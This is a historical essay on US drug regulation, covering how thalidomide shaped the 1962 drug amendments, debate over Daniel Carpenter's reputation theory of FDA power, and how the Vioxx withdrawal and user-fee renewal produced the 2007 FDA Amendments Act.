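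Anthony Celebrezze, who had just become health secretary, wanted the consent rule to be compulsory so that nobody could press him to waive it. Sonosky nearly begged Hruska's aide to keep the word "shall". The conference committee kept the word, but let doctors forgo consent if seeking it was not feasible or, in their judgement, would be bad for the patient. Eastland missed part of the conference because of the crisis over James Meredith's admission to the University of Mississippi, and gave Hruska his proxy. Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October.

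### What survived

The table compares the main parts of S. 1552, as Kefauver introduced it in 1961, with the law.

| Result | S. 1552 in 1961 | Law of 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Three years of exclusive patent rights, then compulsory licences | No limit |
| Dropped | No patent on a modified drug unless it was a better treatment | No such rule |
| Replaced | Federal licence for makers of prescription drugs | Registration of drug makers, inspection every two years and a duty to follow good manufacturing practice |
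| Weakened | Government must set generic names | Government may set them |
| Kept | No automatic approval of new drugs | Same, with deadlines for the secretary |
| Kept, then defined | New drugs must be effective | "Substantial evidence" of effectiveness, from adequate and well-controlled investigations |
| Extended | Government testing of each batch, for more antibiotics than before | All antibiotics for people, but not those only for animals |
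| Added in 1962 | None | Immediate suspension of a drug that poses an imminent hazard |
| Added in 1962 | None | Patients' consent to experimental drugs, with exceptions |

Kefauver kept one measure aimed at prices, a requirement that labels print the generic name at least half as large as the brand name. The House had wanted to require this only at the first and most conspicuous places where the brand name appeared in a brochure. Cutler waved a brochure at the department's officials to show how often the generic name would otherwise have to be repeated. Rankin said that the FDA had considered the rules on names "a bunch of hog-wash", but that he had since come to think they mattered because names affect what doctors prescribe.

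Licensing failed partly because the FDA's lawyer, William Goodrich, thought it too drastic to use. He remembered a maker of animal medicines that had concealed the deaths of two hogs in its research. Officials could have taken away its licence, but could not bring themselves to close a business over that. Rankin recalled a similar argument about the vaccine law of 1902. Goodrich said that law had never put a company out of business, although some had closed rather than face its first inspectors. He preferred to treat any drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, which let the FDA seize the product and prosecute without closing the company. The industry proposed the registration rule. Large manufacturers said inspectors visited them all the time, and wanted small "bathtub" producers inspected too.

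The law also gave the FDA authority over prescription drug advertisements, which Congress had left with the FTC in 1938. The FTC kept authority over other advertising. Its chairman, Rand Dixon, who had once worked for Kefauver's subcommittee, complained to a congressman that the FTC would regulate the drug advertisements better, but the President had already endorsed the change and the complaint went no further.

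### How approval became a decision

Under the 1938 Act, the secretary had 60 to 180 days to stop a new drug, and any hearing had to fit within that time. The new law gave the secretary 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. The company had 30 days to request one, and the hearing had to begin within another 90 days. The secretary then had to decide within 90 days of the date set for the final written arguments. The law did not limit how long the hearing itself could last.

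The more important change was that a drug now stayed off the market until the secretary approved it, even if the secretary missed a deadline. Under the old law, delay had worked in the company's favour. The change turned the premarket review of 1938 into premarket approval, which is close to the positive finding that Copeland's short bill of 1937 had required.

Thalidomide's near-approval was not due to the automatic-approval rule, however, because Kelsey had kept the deadline from passing by returning the application. Ellenbogen thought an alert FDA would never have let an application take effect by default. But the old rule depended on a reviewer acting in time, and a company could use the deadline to pressure her.

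### An efficacy rule after a safety disaster

Rankin had no doubt that thalidomide got the efficacy requirement into law, but he added that the episode "didn't have to do with efficacy at all". Thalidomide was an effective sedative but a dangerous one, and the 1938 Act already let the FDA refuse a drug that its maker had not shown to be safe.

The new requirement might still have helped indirectly. A reviewer who received a file of testimonials could now refuse it explicitly for lack of well-controlled studies, and better studies of whether a drug works also tend to reveal more of its side effects. But they would not necessarily have revealed thalidomide's risk to a foetus, because an adequate, well-controlled trial of a sleeping pill could have produced favourable results in men and older women alone.

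The tighter rules on experimental drugs addressed the disaster more directly, because Merrell's tablets had reached American patients as research supplies. The law authorised the secretary to require tests, including animal tests, before a company tried a drug on people. According to Tantibanchachai, it also led to requirements, in force from 7 February 1963, that companies send the FDA a detailed plan of each clinical study and report its progress, and that the doctors involved keep records of who received the drug. But Ellenbogen recalled that Celebrezze had proposed new regulations on experimental drugs before the law passed, using powers dating from 1938. The department could therefore have made some of these changes without a new law.

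McFadyen thought that without thalidomide there would probably have been no law. That may be too strong, since by June the department and the industry both wanted some kind of bill, and the committee was approving one. But even if Congress had passed the June version, worthless drugs already on sale could have stayed on the market indefinitely, and new ones could still have gone on sale by default. Rankin gave Kefauver's hearings much of the credit for the timing. He said a law this complicated usually took five to ten years, and that without the hearings the FDA might have got a weaker one towards the end of the 1960s.

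## Did disasters or the FDA's reputation create its power over new drugs?

Congress gave the FDA control over new drugs in two main steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a disaster. In an older version of its online history, the FDA remarks that 1938 was "neither the first nor the last time" that a health bill reached a president only after a therapeutic disaster. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks accounts like this leave out the agency's own role. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs, he argues that the agency and its allies in Congress shaped how people understood each disaster, and that the FDA showed its competence when legislators were deciding whether to give it more power.

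*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Gisela Sin's article on the 1938 Act, calls the usual explanation the "tragedy narrative". In this narrative, a product kills or injures people, the public hears about it and is outraged, and elected officials respond by giving an agency the power to prevent a repetition. The narrative competes with *capture theory*, which holds that regulation tends to benefit the companies it regulates, much as Coleman argues about the vaccine law of 1902.

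The last step of the narrative fits 1938 much better than 1962, when Congress responded to a safety disaster by requiring proof that drugs were effective. If outraged voters push legislators to pass whatever bill is available, as a defender of the narrative can reply, then the disaster explains only why a law passed, and someone else must have decided which powers it contained.

### Carpenter's alternative

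*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its "capacities, intentions, history, and mission" that several audiences hold. The FDA's audiences include Congress, drug companies, doctors, scientists, journalists and patients. Henry Miller, a critic of the book who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, summarises the parts of a reputation in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). People ask whether the agency gets its decisions right, has the expertise to do so, follows proper procedures, and is compassionate and independent of industry.

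Different audiences can hold different beliefs that all help the agency; for example, patients may trust it while companies fear it. In a draft of the book's introduction, Carpenter (2007) writes, "Power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power."

Carpenter divides the FDA's power into three kinds. *Directive power* is the ability to order a company or researcher to do something or stop. The FDA used it in 1937 when it made Massengill send out a stronger warning about Elixir Sulfanilamide.

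*Gatekeeping power* is the ability to keep a product off the market until the agency is satisfied. Few American agencies have it, but Miller names the Environmental Protection Agency, which licenses pesticides, and the part of the Agriculture Department that oversees animal vaccines and genetically engineered plants. A small agency with this power can influence a rich industry, because companies will change their research and labels to get a decision. In Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Keith Whittington gives an example from 1987. Genentech, a biotechnology company, lost a quarter of its stock market value overnight because of a mere suggestion that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about its first major drug.

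*Conceptual power* is the ability to define the terms everyone else has to use. FDA officials divided human trials into phases and decided what counts as evidence that a drug is effective. A former FDA official who reviewed Carpenter's book for the magazine Asterisk points out that this influence extends well beyond American law. China began reforming its drug reviews in 2015 and largely copied the FDA's approach, although the FDA has no authority over Chinese regulators.

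No statute grants conceptual power, so a theory about why Congress passes laws can't fully explain it. Gatekeeping power is harder for Carpenter to explain by reputation, because Congress granted it after a disaster.

### Who noticed the Elixir deaths?

Carpenter argues that the outcry of 1937 did not come directly from the deaths. As Asterisk's reviewer summarises his account, newspapers gave the story limited coverage at first because most of the victims were Black men. Sympathy spread only after the Agriculture Department helped write a report that drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Whittington, by contrast, writes that newspapers presented the deaths as a case of southern Black patients taking a remedy for venereal disease, and that this was "not particularly accurate".

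Whittington's version fits the figures better. The Scientist reports that 71 adults and 34 children died, so Black men could have been a majority only if they made up about three-quarters of the adults. Eight of the first nine victims an FDA inspector confirmed were children. Newspapers may still have ignored the victims because editors believed most were Black.

The girl was six-year-old Joan Nidiffer. Her mother wrote to President Roosevelt asking him to stop the sale of drugs "that will take little lives" and enclosed a photograph, which many newspapers printed, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*. Whittington says that Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace distributed photographs of her. Officials chose which victim the public would see, although the letter and photograph came from her mother. On 16 November 1937 the Senate directed the Department of Agriculture to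 report on the disaster, according to an FDA chronology. This gave officials an opening to present their own account and remedy.

The coverage began before the official report. The American Medical Association (AMA) had warned the public in October, and reporters had travelled with FDA staff during the recall. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes a heated exchange between Massengill and *Time*, which had quoted a federal agent saying the company's staff "just throw drugs together". A week-by-week count of newspaper stories would show how much the report and the photograph added to the coverage.

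Cavers gives a stronger reason to doubt the tragedy narrative. He wrote that the food and drug bill never attracted wide public attention, and that five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA asking what had happened to it. The deaths may have horrified many people who did not connect them to a bill in Congress, though FDA officials and the women's organisations did. Junod credits a book by Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, with helping to win these organisations over.

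The recall was good evidence of the FDA's competence, though ACSH, an advocacy group, complains that the agency later took most of the credit for a response that the AMA had begun. The AMA did act first, but only the FDA had the staff and legal authority to track down the bottles. Even so, in March 1938, five months after the recall began, Congress left drug advertising with the FTC, although the FDA had wanted control of it. If the recall impressed legislators, it mainly persuaded them that the FDA could deal with poisonous drugs.

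### Did the FDA want to license drugs before 1937?

Carpenter's case would be stronger if the FDA had been seeking control over new drugs before the elixir killed anyone. Asterisk's reviewer writes that it had, and had wanted the authority to approve drugs "for some time". Cavers gives almost the opposite impression. He and the other drafters of the 1933 bill kept to the FDA's policing role, and he thought licensing was out of reach. Most of the suggestions for that bill came from the FDA, so he would probably have mentioned it if FDA officials had pressed for licensing.

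There are some signs of earlier interest. Tugwell remembered a long talk with the FDA's chief about a clause on new drugs. AIHP reports that after medical journals warned of sulfanilamide's dangers, the FDA surveyed its makers in the summer of 1937, and an outline for regulating the drug followed. But the survey and outline concerned a single drug, and neither episode amounts to asking Congress for a general power to license medicines.

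Both accounts could be right if some officials liked the idea but did not think it worth requesting. According to Whittington, they began arguing publicly for a "governmental licensing system" after the deaths. The disaster therefore changed what the FDA was prepared to ask for. But Congress could have responded to the same deaths by banning poisonous drugs, as the waiting bill already proposed, or by requiring every ingredient to be listed. Its choice of premarket review over these milder remedies is the best evidence of the agency's influence in 1938.

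### The timing of the Kelsey story

The American press reported on thalidomide several times before July 1962, but few people seem to have noticed. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes a *Time* article from that February, headlined "Sleeping Pill Nightmare", that gave the drug's American brand name. *Time* mentioned thalidomide again in March, and *The New York Times* reported Helen Taussig's findings on page 37 on 12 April.

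Carpenter calls Kelsey's public triumph "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". It began with an article in *The Washington Post* on 15 July. Kefauver's staff had tipped off the *Post*, whose editors considered their science reporter dull and gave the story to Morton Mintz, who was known for his indignation. The article, reprinted in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, credits "the skepticism and stubbornness of a Government physician" with preventing an American tragedy. Within a month, President Kennedy had given Kelsey a medal.

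The basic facts about the birth defects had been in print for months. The story leaked in July added a heroine, ran on the front page and came when a bill needed support. This is strong evidence that a disaster does not automatically produce an outcry. But the leak worked partly because Americans were in danger. Merrell had warned only 37 of the more than 1,200 doctors it had supplied, so patients were still taking thalidomide that summer.

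The episode is weaker evidence for the FDA's own influence. FDA staff confirmed the details and Kelsey gave Mintz an interview, but Kefauver's side chose the timing. Carpenter's theory covers the agency and its allies together, so it is hard to tell whether the FDA's reputation or a skilled policy entrepreneur was responsible.

Not every politician accepted the account that flattered the FDA. When Senator Hubert Humphrey called a hearing on 30 July, he said that thalidomide had stayed off the American market "by chance", according to Realtime1960s' *Senate Hearing on Thalidomide Called by Sen. Humphrey*. Legislators could support a stronger law whether they thought the FDA had earned more authority by being careful or needed it because it had been lucky. Kefauver drew a third argument from the agency's records. In a letter reported in *Kefauver Alleges Inadequate Tests Of Thalidomide*, he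 said the FDA's file showed that Merrell had tested the drug only on rats and mice, and that this had convinced him his bill needed strengthening.

The FDA has continued to repeat the heroic version. Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, an article the agency published for the law's anniversary in 2012, suggests that the legislation might not have been proposed without the persistence of Kelsey and two members of Congress. But Kefauver had introduced his bill fifteen months before the *Post* made Kelsey famous.

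### What the FDA did without a new law

Whittington describes an FDA that kept extending its reach during the 1950s. The agency made companies submit package inserts and marketing brochures for approval before sending them to doctors. It required a new application, with clinical trials, for a lower dose of a drug already on sale. Its inspectors even claimed the right to review personnel policies in factories. If disasters alone had increased the FDA's power, that power should have stayed about the same between 1938 and 1962.

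Because FDA reviewers routinely weighed a drug's benefits against its risks, they also asked whether it did better than a placebo or an existing treatment. Opponents said the 1938 Act gave the FDA no authority over efficacy. The 1962 efficacy requirement thus partly wrote into law what reviewers were already doing.

Besides the rule that let new drugs go on sale by default, other evidence makes the FDA of the 1950s look less formidable. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that Barbara Moulton, who had inside knowledge of the approval process, testified to the Senate as a whistleblower shortly before Kelsey joined the agency in 1960. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* presents the FDA's regulation of psychiatric drugs already on the market between 1938 and 1982 as a weak spot in an otherwise strong institution. The FDA had the most influence while a company was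 waiting for permission to sell. That influence depended on the review Congress had created after the elixir deaths, however creatively officials later used it.

Similarly, on 10 August 1962, almost two weeks before the Senate voted on Kefauver's bill, the department proposed new regulations for trials of experimental drugs. It relied on the 1938 Act's exemption for research drugs, and took the view that the secretary could attach conditions to that exemption. The final rules helped establish the division of human trials into phases.

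Carpenter can reasonably cite these rules as power that officials built for themselves, since there was little public demand for phased trials. But the department had held the same legal authority for 24 years, and it proposed the rules less than four weeks after the *Post*'s article. The publicity explains the timing of the rules better than the FDA's reputation does.

### Can reputation explain too much?

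The same timing problem applies to the laws. Reputations usually change slowly, but the Senate Judiciary Committee weakened Kefauver's bill in June 1962 and helped strengthen it in August. The FDA's standing did rise that summer, but the publicity that raised it also alarmed the public, so the effects of reputation and alarm are hard to separate.

Carpenter can accept that disasters matter. Kathleen Boozang, a law professor who reviewed his book for Jotwell in 2012, notes that he calls them "policy tragedies" and thinks the responses to them contributed both to new laws and to the FDA's reputation. He could say that a disaster determines when Congress acts and that an agency's reputation affects how much power Congress gives it. This is plausible, but more modest than the claim by his publisher, Princeton University Press, that reputation has been "the primary source" of the FDA's power.

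Reputation can also explain opposite decisions. Officials who delay a drug may be protecting their reputation for rigour, and those who approve it quickly may be protecting their reputation for compassion. In the 1980s, AIDS and cancer patients demanded faster access to new medicines, and the FDA created quicker routes to approval. These reforms are consistent with the view in many histories that activists forced the change, but also with Carpenter's view, as Asterisk's reviewer explains it, that the agency was responding tactfully to an audience while preserving its principles.

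Carpenter's best defence is that he defines reputation in terms of particular beliefs and audiences. A researcher could record what Congress, doctors and patients thought of the FDA before a decision, then predict which of them officials would try hardest to satisfy. Without a prediction made in advance, almost any decision can look like an attempt to protect the agency's reputation.

Miller prefers an explanation based on officials' self-interest. An official who approves a harmful drug may face hostile newspapers and a congressional investigation, but few people notice when an official delays a useful one. Officials also gain from larger budgets and wider responsibilities. This accounts well for the caution that Miller saw at the FDA, but it does less to explain why Congress gave such cautious officials a veto.

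An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FDA did not deserve the reputation it gained from thalidomide. The article is right that others discovered the birth defects while Kelsey was waiting for more information from Merrell, but her questions were sensible, and it was her job to wait for the answers.

The Cato article's more damaging story is doubtful. It cites Solomon Steiner, who said that Kelsey had mislaid part of Merrell's application and kept asking for more material partly to hide the loss. Steiner was supposedly her colleague at Lederle Labs, a drug company, after her career at the FDA, but she did not leave the FDA until 2005, when she was 90. The article also claims that the FDA learned of the danger at the same time as the public, but Merrell telephoned Kelsey about it on 30 November 1961, more than seven months before most Americans had heard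 of thalidomide.

Much of the Cato article's argument supports Carpenter's account of 1962. The article agrees that the issue might have faded if Kefauver had not persuaded the press to take it up, and that the law did not follow naturally from the disaster. An agency can also benefit from a reputation it has not fully earned. Carpenter is more favourable to the FDA, and writes that there is "nothing false or mythical" about the relationship between power and reputation. The article's main complaint is that the efficacy requirement has kept useful drugs from patients. This is a criticism of whether the law was wise, and even if it is correct, it does not show who got the law passed.

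### Comparing trusted and distrusted agencies

The laws of 1938 and 1962 can't show whether disasters or reputation gave the FDA its power, because in each case a disaster coincided with praise for the agency. A better test would compare similar disasters in fields where the responsible agencies had very different reputations, and would also include trusted agencies that had no disaster to exploit. The table shows what a researcher should find if each explanation were true in its simplest form.

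| Situation | If disasters create power | If reputation creates power |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, trusted agency | Agency gains power | Agency gains power |
| Disaster, distrusted agency | Agency gains power | Congress turns to another body or does nothing |
| No disaster, trusted agency | Little change | Agency gains power gradually |

The FDA's expansion in the 1950s belongs in the last row and supports Carpenter's argument. The cases in the middle row fit his argument less well. Congress returned preparedness work to FEMA after Hurricane Katrina, when the agency's reputation was very poor. It also gave the FDA new powers in 2007, after the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job on drug safety and efficacy had fallen from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, according to Asterisk's reviewer. Carpenter could answer that the FDA would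 have received even more power if people had trusted it, and he does say that some of his claims concern what might have happened under slightly different circumstances. Such claims are hard to check without a comparable agency.

The Public Health Service is a third comparison. Its laboratory was small and little known when Congress gave the service a role in licensing vaccine makers in 1902. Reputation seems to have mattered more afterwards, when concern for it led officials to limit their own reach. Coleman finds that they generally interpreted the law narrowly because they had no authority to refuse a licence to a useless product and did not want worthless medicines to carry the government's approval.

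A researcher could also compare the FDA's authority over different products. Boozang points to Congress's treatment of tobacco, medical devices and dietary supplements as a reason to doubt that an agency could again acquire the kind of power the FDA has over new drugs, and Whittington notes that supplements have largely escaped the FDA's control. The FDA's authority has varied widely across these products, so its general reputation can't be the whole explanation. Industry opposition or the lack of a suitable disaster may account for the difference, but legislators may also have trusted the FDA's judgement more on medicines than on cigarettes.

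The FDA's recent troubles test whether an agency that loses its reputation also loses its power. The agency has lost an estimated 15% of its employees to staff cuts that began in 2025, and Asterisk's reviewer describes political leaders who overrule the remaining staff. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said that "the FDA as we've known it is finished". If Carpenter is right, conceptual power should weaken first, as companies and foreign regulators stop treating the agency's standards as a model. Gatekeeping power should last longer because a company still can't sell a new drug without approval, whatever it thinks of the reviewers. The staff cuts complicate this test, since an agency with too few reviewers may lose influence just because it becomes slow.

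During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA made early mistakes over testing but then authorised effective vaccines in record time. Its reputation still fell sharply as the vaccines became a partisan issue. The reviewer blames a wider loss of trust in institutions and a news environment in which the agency has less control over what people hear about it. If the FDA handled another poisoning as well as it handled the elixir recall, it might therefore get much less credit.

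## How did the Vioxx withdrawal lead to the 2007 drug safety law?

The laws of 1938 and 1962 gave the FDA great power before a new drug went on sale, but much less once patients were taking it. If a danger emerged later, the agency could try to remove the drug from the market or ask the company to add a warning, but it had few options between the two. Congress filled part of this gap with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which became law on 27 September 2007. People usually explain the Act as a response to the withdrawal of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had taken off the market three years earlier because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. But Congress also had to renew another law by the end of that month, or the FDA would lose much of the money that paid its drug reviewers.

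### Two trials of Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's drug Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 for arthritis, menstrual pain and other acute pain. Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen can damage the stomach, and Merck hoped to show that Vioxx did so less often. In its VIGOR trial, Merck gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, Vioxx worked as well as naproxen against the arthritis and caused about half as many serious stomach injuries.

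Heart attacks, however, were about five times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives rates of 0.5% and 0.1%, or roughly 20 heart attacks against 4 in groups of about 4,000. The FDA received these results in June 2000. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the results could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck said naproxen was protective. The Vioxx label did not mention the heart risk until April 2002.

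Merck was also running a trial, APPROVe, to test whether Vioxx could prevent bowel growths that may turn into cancer. The trial compared the drug with a placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the result. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. That is about 15 extra events per thousand people treated. The added risk appeared after 18 months, at no more than half the dose used in VIGOR. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

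### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Seven weeks later the Senate Finance Committee held a hearing. In his *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (2004), the chairman said that the hearing would consider allegations of mismanagement by both Merck and the FDA. The main witness against the FDA was David Graham, an epidemiologist in its own Office of Drug Safety, who had spent nearly three years studying Vioxx with Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study used the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took Celebrex, a rival drug in the same class.

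In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham told senators that high doses of Vioxx raised the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death to 3.7 times that of Celebrex, and low doses to 1.5 times. He said that FDA managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that one had called the study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

Graham gave several estimates of the harm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a 2026 study, gives a much larger worldwide estimate.

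| Extra cases | What they include | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 28,000 | Heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US | Kaiser records, comparing Vioxx with Celebrex |
| 88,000 to 139,000 | Heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US | Risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe |
| Up to 160,000 | Heart attacks and strokes | Estimate by the cardiologist Eric Topol |
| 1.3 million | Major cardiovascular events worldwide | APPROVe's added risk, applied to 80 million users |

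The estimates differ partly because each depends on what researchers compared Vioxx with. The Kaiser figure is too low if Celebrex also raises the risk of heart attacks, but the evidence on that conflicts. VIGOR overstates the danger of Vioxx if naproxen gives even a little protection. The worldwide figure is probably much too high, because it is calculated as if every user were a patient in APPROVe, where the added risk took 18 months to appear. Many people must have taken Vioxx for acute pain for only a few days or weeks.

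Graham thought that 30% to 40% of the people in his middle range had died, or about 26,000 to 56,000 people. Even the low end is about 250 times the death toll of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Investigators could identify the elixir's victims, but heart attacks are common, and nobody could tell which ones Vioxx had caused.

Graham asked the senators to imagine two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. He also showed them a graph with Vioxx beside the disasters of 1937 and 1961, and called Vioxx possibly the worst drug safety catastrophe in history. The harm from Vioxx built up too slowly to count as a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but the withdrawal was sudden and public.

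### Two sets of bills

Senators Grassley, a Republican, and Christopher Dodd, a Democrat, introduced the Food and Drug Administration Safety Act in the spring of 2005. FDAnews' *Senate Bill Would Create Independent FDA Drug Safety Center* (2005) describes a new centre for drugs already on sale, with $500 million over five years and a director who would report to the FDA commissioner. The centre could have withdrawn drugs, ordered companies to run trials and checked their advertisements.

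Graham had argued for this kind of separation. The officials who approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and he said they reacted to bad news with "denial, rejection and heat". The Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade them. He also complained that they treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, which often required a study too large to carry out.

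Grassley, like Kefauver, was handicapped by not being on the committee that handled drug laws. That committee, Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, held two hearings on drug safety early in 2005. Its chairman, Michael Enzi, and its senior Democrat, Edward Kennedy, put a draft bill on the committee's website and received dozens of comments. In August 2006 they introduced the bill as S. 3807, which kept the safety staff where they were.

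The main idea in S. 3807 was the *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, or REMS, an enforceable safety plan for each new drug. A plan might require the company only to report new evidence of side effects. For a more dangerous drug, the plan could also require further studies, limit advertising or allow only specially trained doctors to prescribe the drug. The company and the FDA would review the plan at least once a year for three years.

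### The Institute of Medicine report

In November 2004, when attention to Vioxx was at its height, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the government on health, to examine how the country monitored drugs after approval. Graham told the Senate not to expect "anything meaningful" from the study. He said earlier reviewers had treated the safety staff as the problem and asked how to make them fit in.

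The resulting committee was harder on the FDA than he predicted. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), first released in September 2006, describes an agency with too little money, unclear legal powers and a dysfunctional internal culture. The committee did not investigate Vioxx itself. It wanted the FDA to pay as much attention to a drug after approval as before, and made 25 recommendations. It said the FDA should be able to order new warnings and studies, restrict who could supply a risky drug, and fine companies that disobeyed. It also recommended that the agency search large databases of health records for signs of harm, and that companies be required to register their trials and publish the results. Other recommendations included a fixed six-year term for the commissioner, a symbol on the label of every new drug, and more money for the agency, preferably from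 taxes.

The IoM committee rejected an independent safety office, however. Its chair, Sheila Burke, argued at a hearing in November 2006 that officials have to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits throughout its life, so the people who study each should work together (Senate HELP Committee, *Building a 21st Century FDA*, 2007). The committee instead wanted a safety specialist on every team that reviewed a new drug, and equal authority for the safety office in decisions about approved drugs. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*, it thought a separate centre might become necessary if milder reforms failed.

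Enzi told the hearing that many of the recommendations had been in his bill "well before the release of the report". Burke said that eleven were very similar to provisions in the bill, but that count was generous. According to a comparison in *Drug Safety* (2007), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the safety part of the version that Enzi and Kennedy introduced the following February had nothing on a fixed term for the commissioner, a new committee on communicating with patients, or joint authority for the safety office. The bill and the report agreed most closely on the FDA's powers over companies.

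### A law with an expiry date

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs so it could hire more staff and decide faster. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010) reports that the average review time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 in 1994. By 2007 the fees supplied 44.7% of the FDA's budget for human drugs. The authority to collect them lasted only five years at a time and was next due to expire on 1 October 2007.

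Before each renewal, FDA officials and drug companies negotiate in private over how the agency will use the fees, and then send Congress a letter setting out what they agreed. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) describes parallel meetings with patient groups and other outsiders, which mainly serve as listening sessions. Companies therefore have a say before a renewal reaches Congress, but legislators can then add provisions that the companies did not ask for.

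Everyone involved knew about this scheduled window in advance. The Institute of Medicine's committee mentioned the expiry date in its report, and Burke told senators that the renewal was an opportunity. In February 2007 Kennedy, who now chaired the Senate health committee, and Enzi reintroduced their bill as S. 484. They said at a hearing that new safety powers went "hand in hand" with the fees, according to *Senate panel jointly looks at safety bill and PDUFA*.

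The Senate passed a combined bill on 9 May, and the House passed its own on 11 July. The FDA had wanted Congress to finish before August, but the two chambers were still negotiating in September. Congress could have extended the fees for a few months and left the safety provisions for later. The Pink Sheet's *User Fees* reports that Enzi called this "not an option" because anxious staff might leave.

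By then the FDA was preparing to send letters on Friday 21 September warning about 2,000 employees, many of them doctors and scientists, that they could lose their jobs. On Wednesday 19 September the House passed a new 400-page compromise by 405 votes to 7. A Republican aide complained in the Los Angeles Times article *House acts to prevent FDA layoff notices* that negotiators had "mashed together" the bill at the last minute. Two Republican senators, Tom Coburn and Richard Burr, had been holding up the bill over lawsuits against drug companies, but they gave way and the Senate approved it on Thursday.

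### What Congress adopted and what it left out

The table sets the main recommendations beside the bill of February 2007 and the final law.

| Recommended in 2006 | Enzi–Kennedy bill, 2007 | Act of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA can require studies after approval | Yes, as part of a REMS | Yes, if the case meets certain conditions |
| FDA can order changes to labels | Yes, as part of a REMS | Yes, for newly discovered risks |
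| FDA can restrict how companies supply a risky drug | Yes, with a REMS for every new drug | Yes, with a REMS where the FDA finds one necessary |
| Search large health databases for signs of harm | Not included | A system to scan insurance and pharmacy claims |
| Compulsory registration of trials, with results | Yes | Yes, in an expanded public database |
| Joint authority for the safety office | Not included | Not included |
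| Symbol on new drugs and limits on advertising to patients | No symbol, but a possible ban on such advertising for up to two years | No symbol or ban, but clearer warnings in advertisements |
| Six-year term for the commissioner | Not included | Not included |
| More money, preferably from taxes | Money from fees | $225 million in extra fees over five years |

The new money mattered because earlier versions of the fee law had mostly limited spending to work done before a drug was approved. Kennedy told the Senate that the budget for monitoring approved drugs would rise from about $25 million to nearly $80 million in the first year (Congressional Record, 2007). He noted that one cholesterol drug, Lipitor, had American sales of almost $6.6 billion in 2006.

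Grassley and Dodd did not get their independent centre. Grassley also offered a weaker amendment that would have left the safety office in place but given it joint authority with the office that approved drugs. The Institute of Medicine's experts, who opposed a separate centre, had recommended much the same arrangement. The Senate rejected the amendment by a single vote, as Grassley wrote in Roll Call's *FDA Too Close to Drug Companies It Regulates* (2007).

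Because of this omission, the Act might not have prevented the Vioxx disaster. Its new powers could have helped. The FDA spent almost 18 months negotiating with Merck over the heart warning, which the power to order new warnings could have shortened. The agency could also have ordered a trial of the heart risk after VIGOR instead of waiting for a trial about bowel growths. But by Graham's account, senior officials saw no outstanding safety problem six weeks before the withdrawal. If he was right, they would probably not have used the new powers. The Act did not let the safety office use them on its own.

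### Did drug companies accept the law to protect the fees?

When the Institute of Medicine's report came out, a spokeswoman for the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that it would be a mistake to think the safety system was "seriously flawed". Many companies also disliked the REMS proposal. A year later, the trade association praised the Act as "a critical step". Companies may have put up with the new safety powers because they wanted the fees renewed. They had already agreed to pay higher fees, and losing 2,000 FDA employees would have delayed decisions on their products.

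By September, the bill also contained less that drug companies opposed. MM+M, a trade magazine for drug marketers, concluded that the drug and advertising industries "largely got what they wanted". Congress had dropped a possible ban on advertising new drugs to patients and a proposal for the FDA to approve advertisements in advance. BioCentury's *States' rights trump FDA* (2007) reports that late bargaining also reduced the fines for breaking a safety plan and removed the proposed symbol for new drugs. Companies that tested drugs on children kept six months of extra protection from competition, although some legislators had wanted to halve it for the best-selling drugs.

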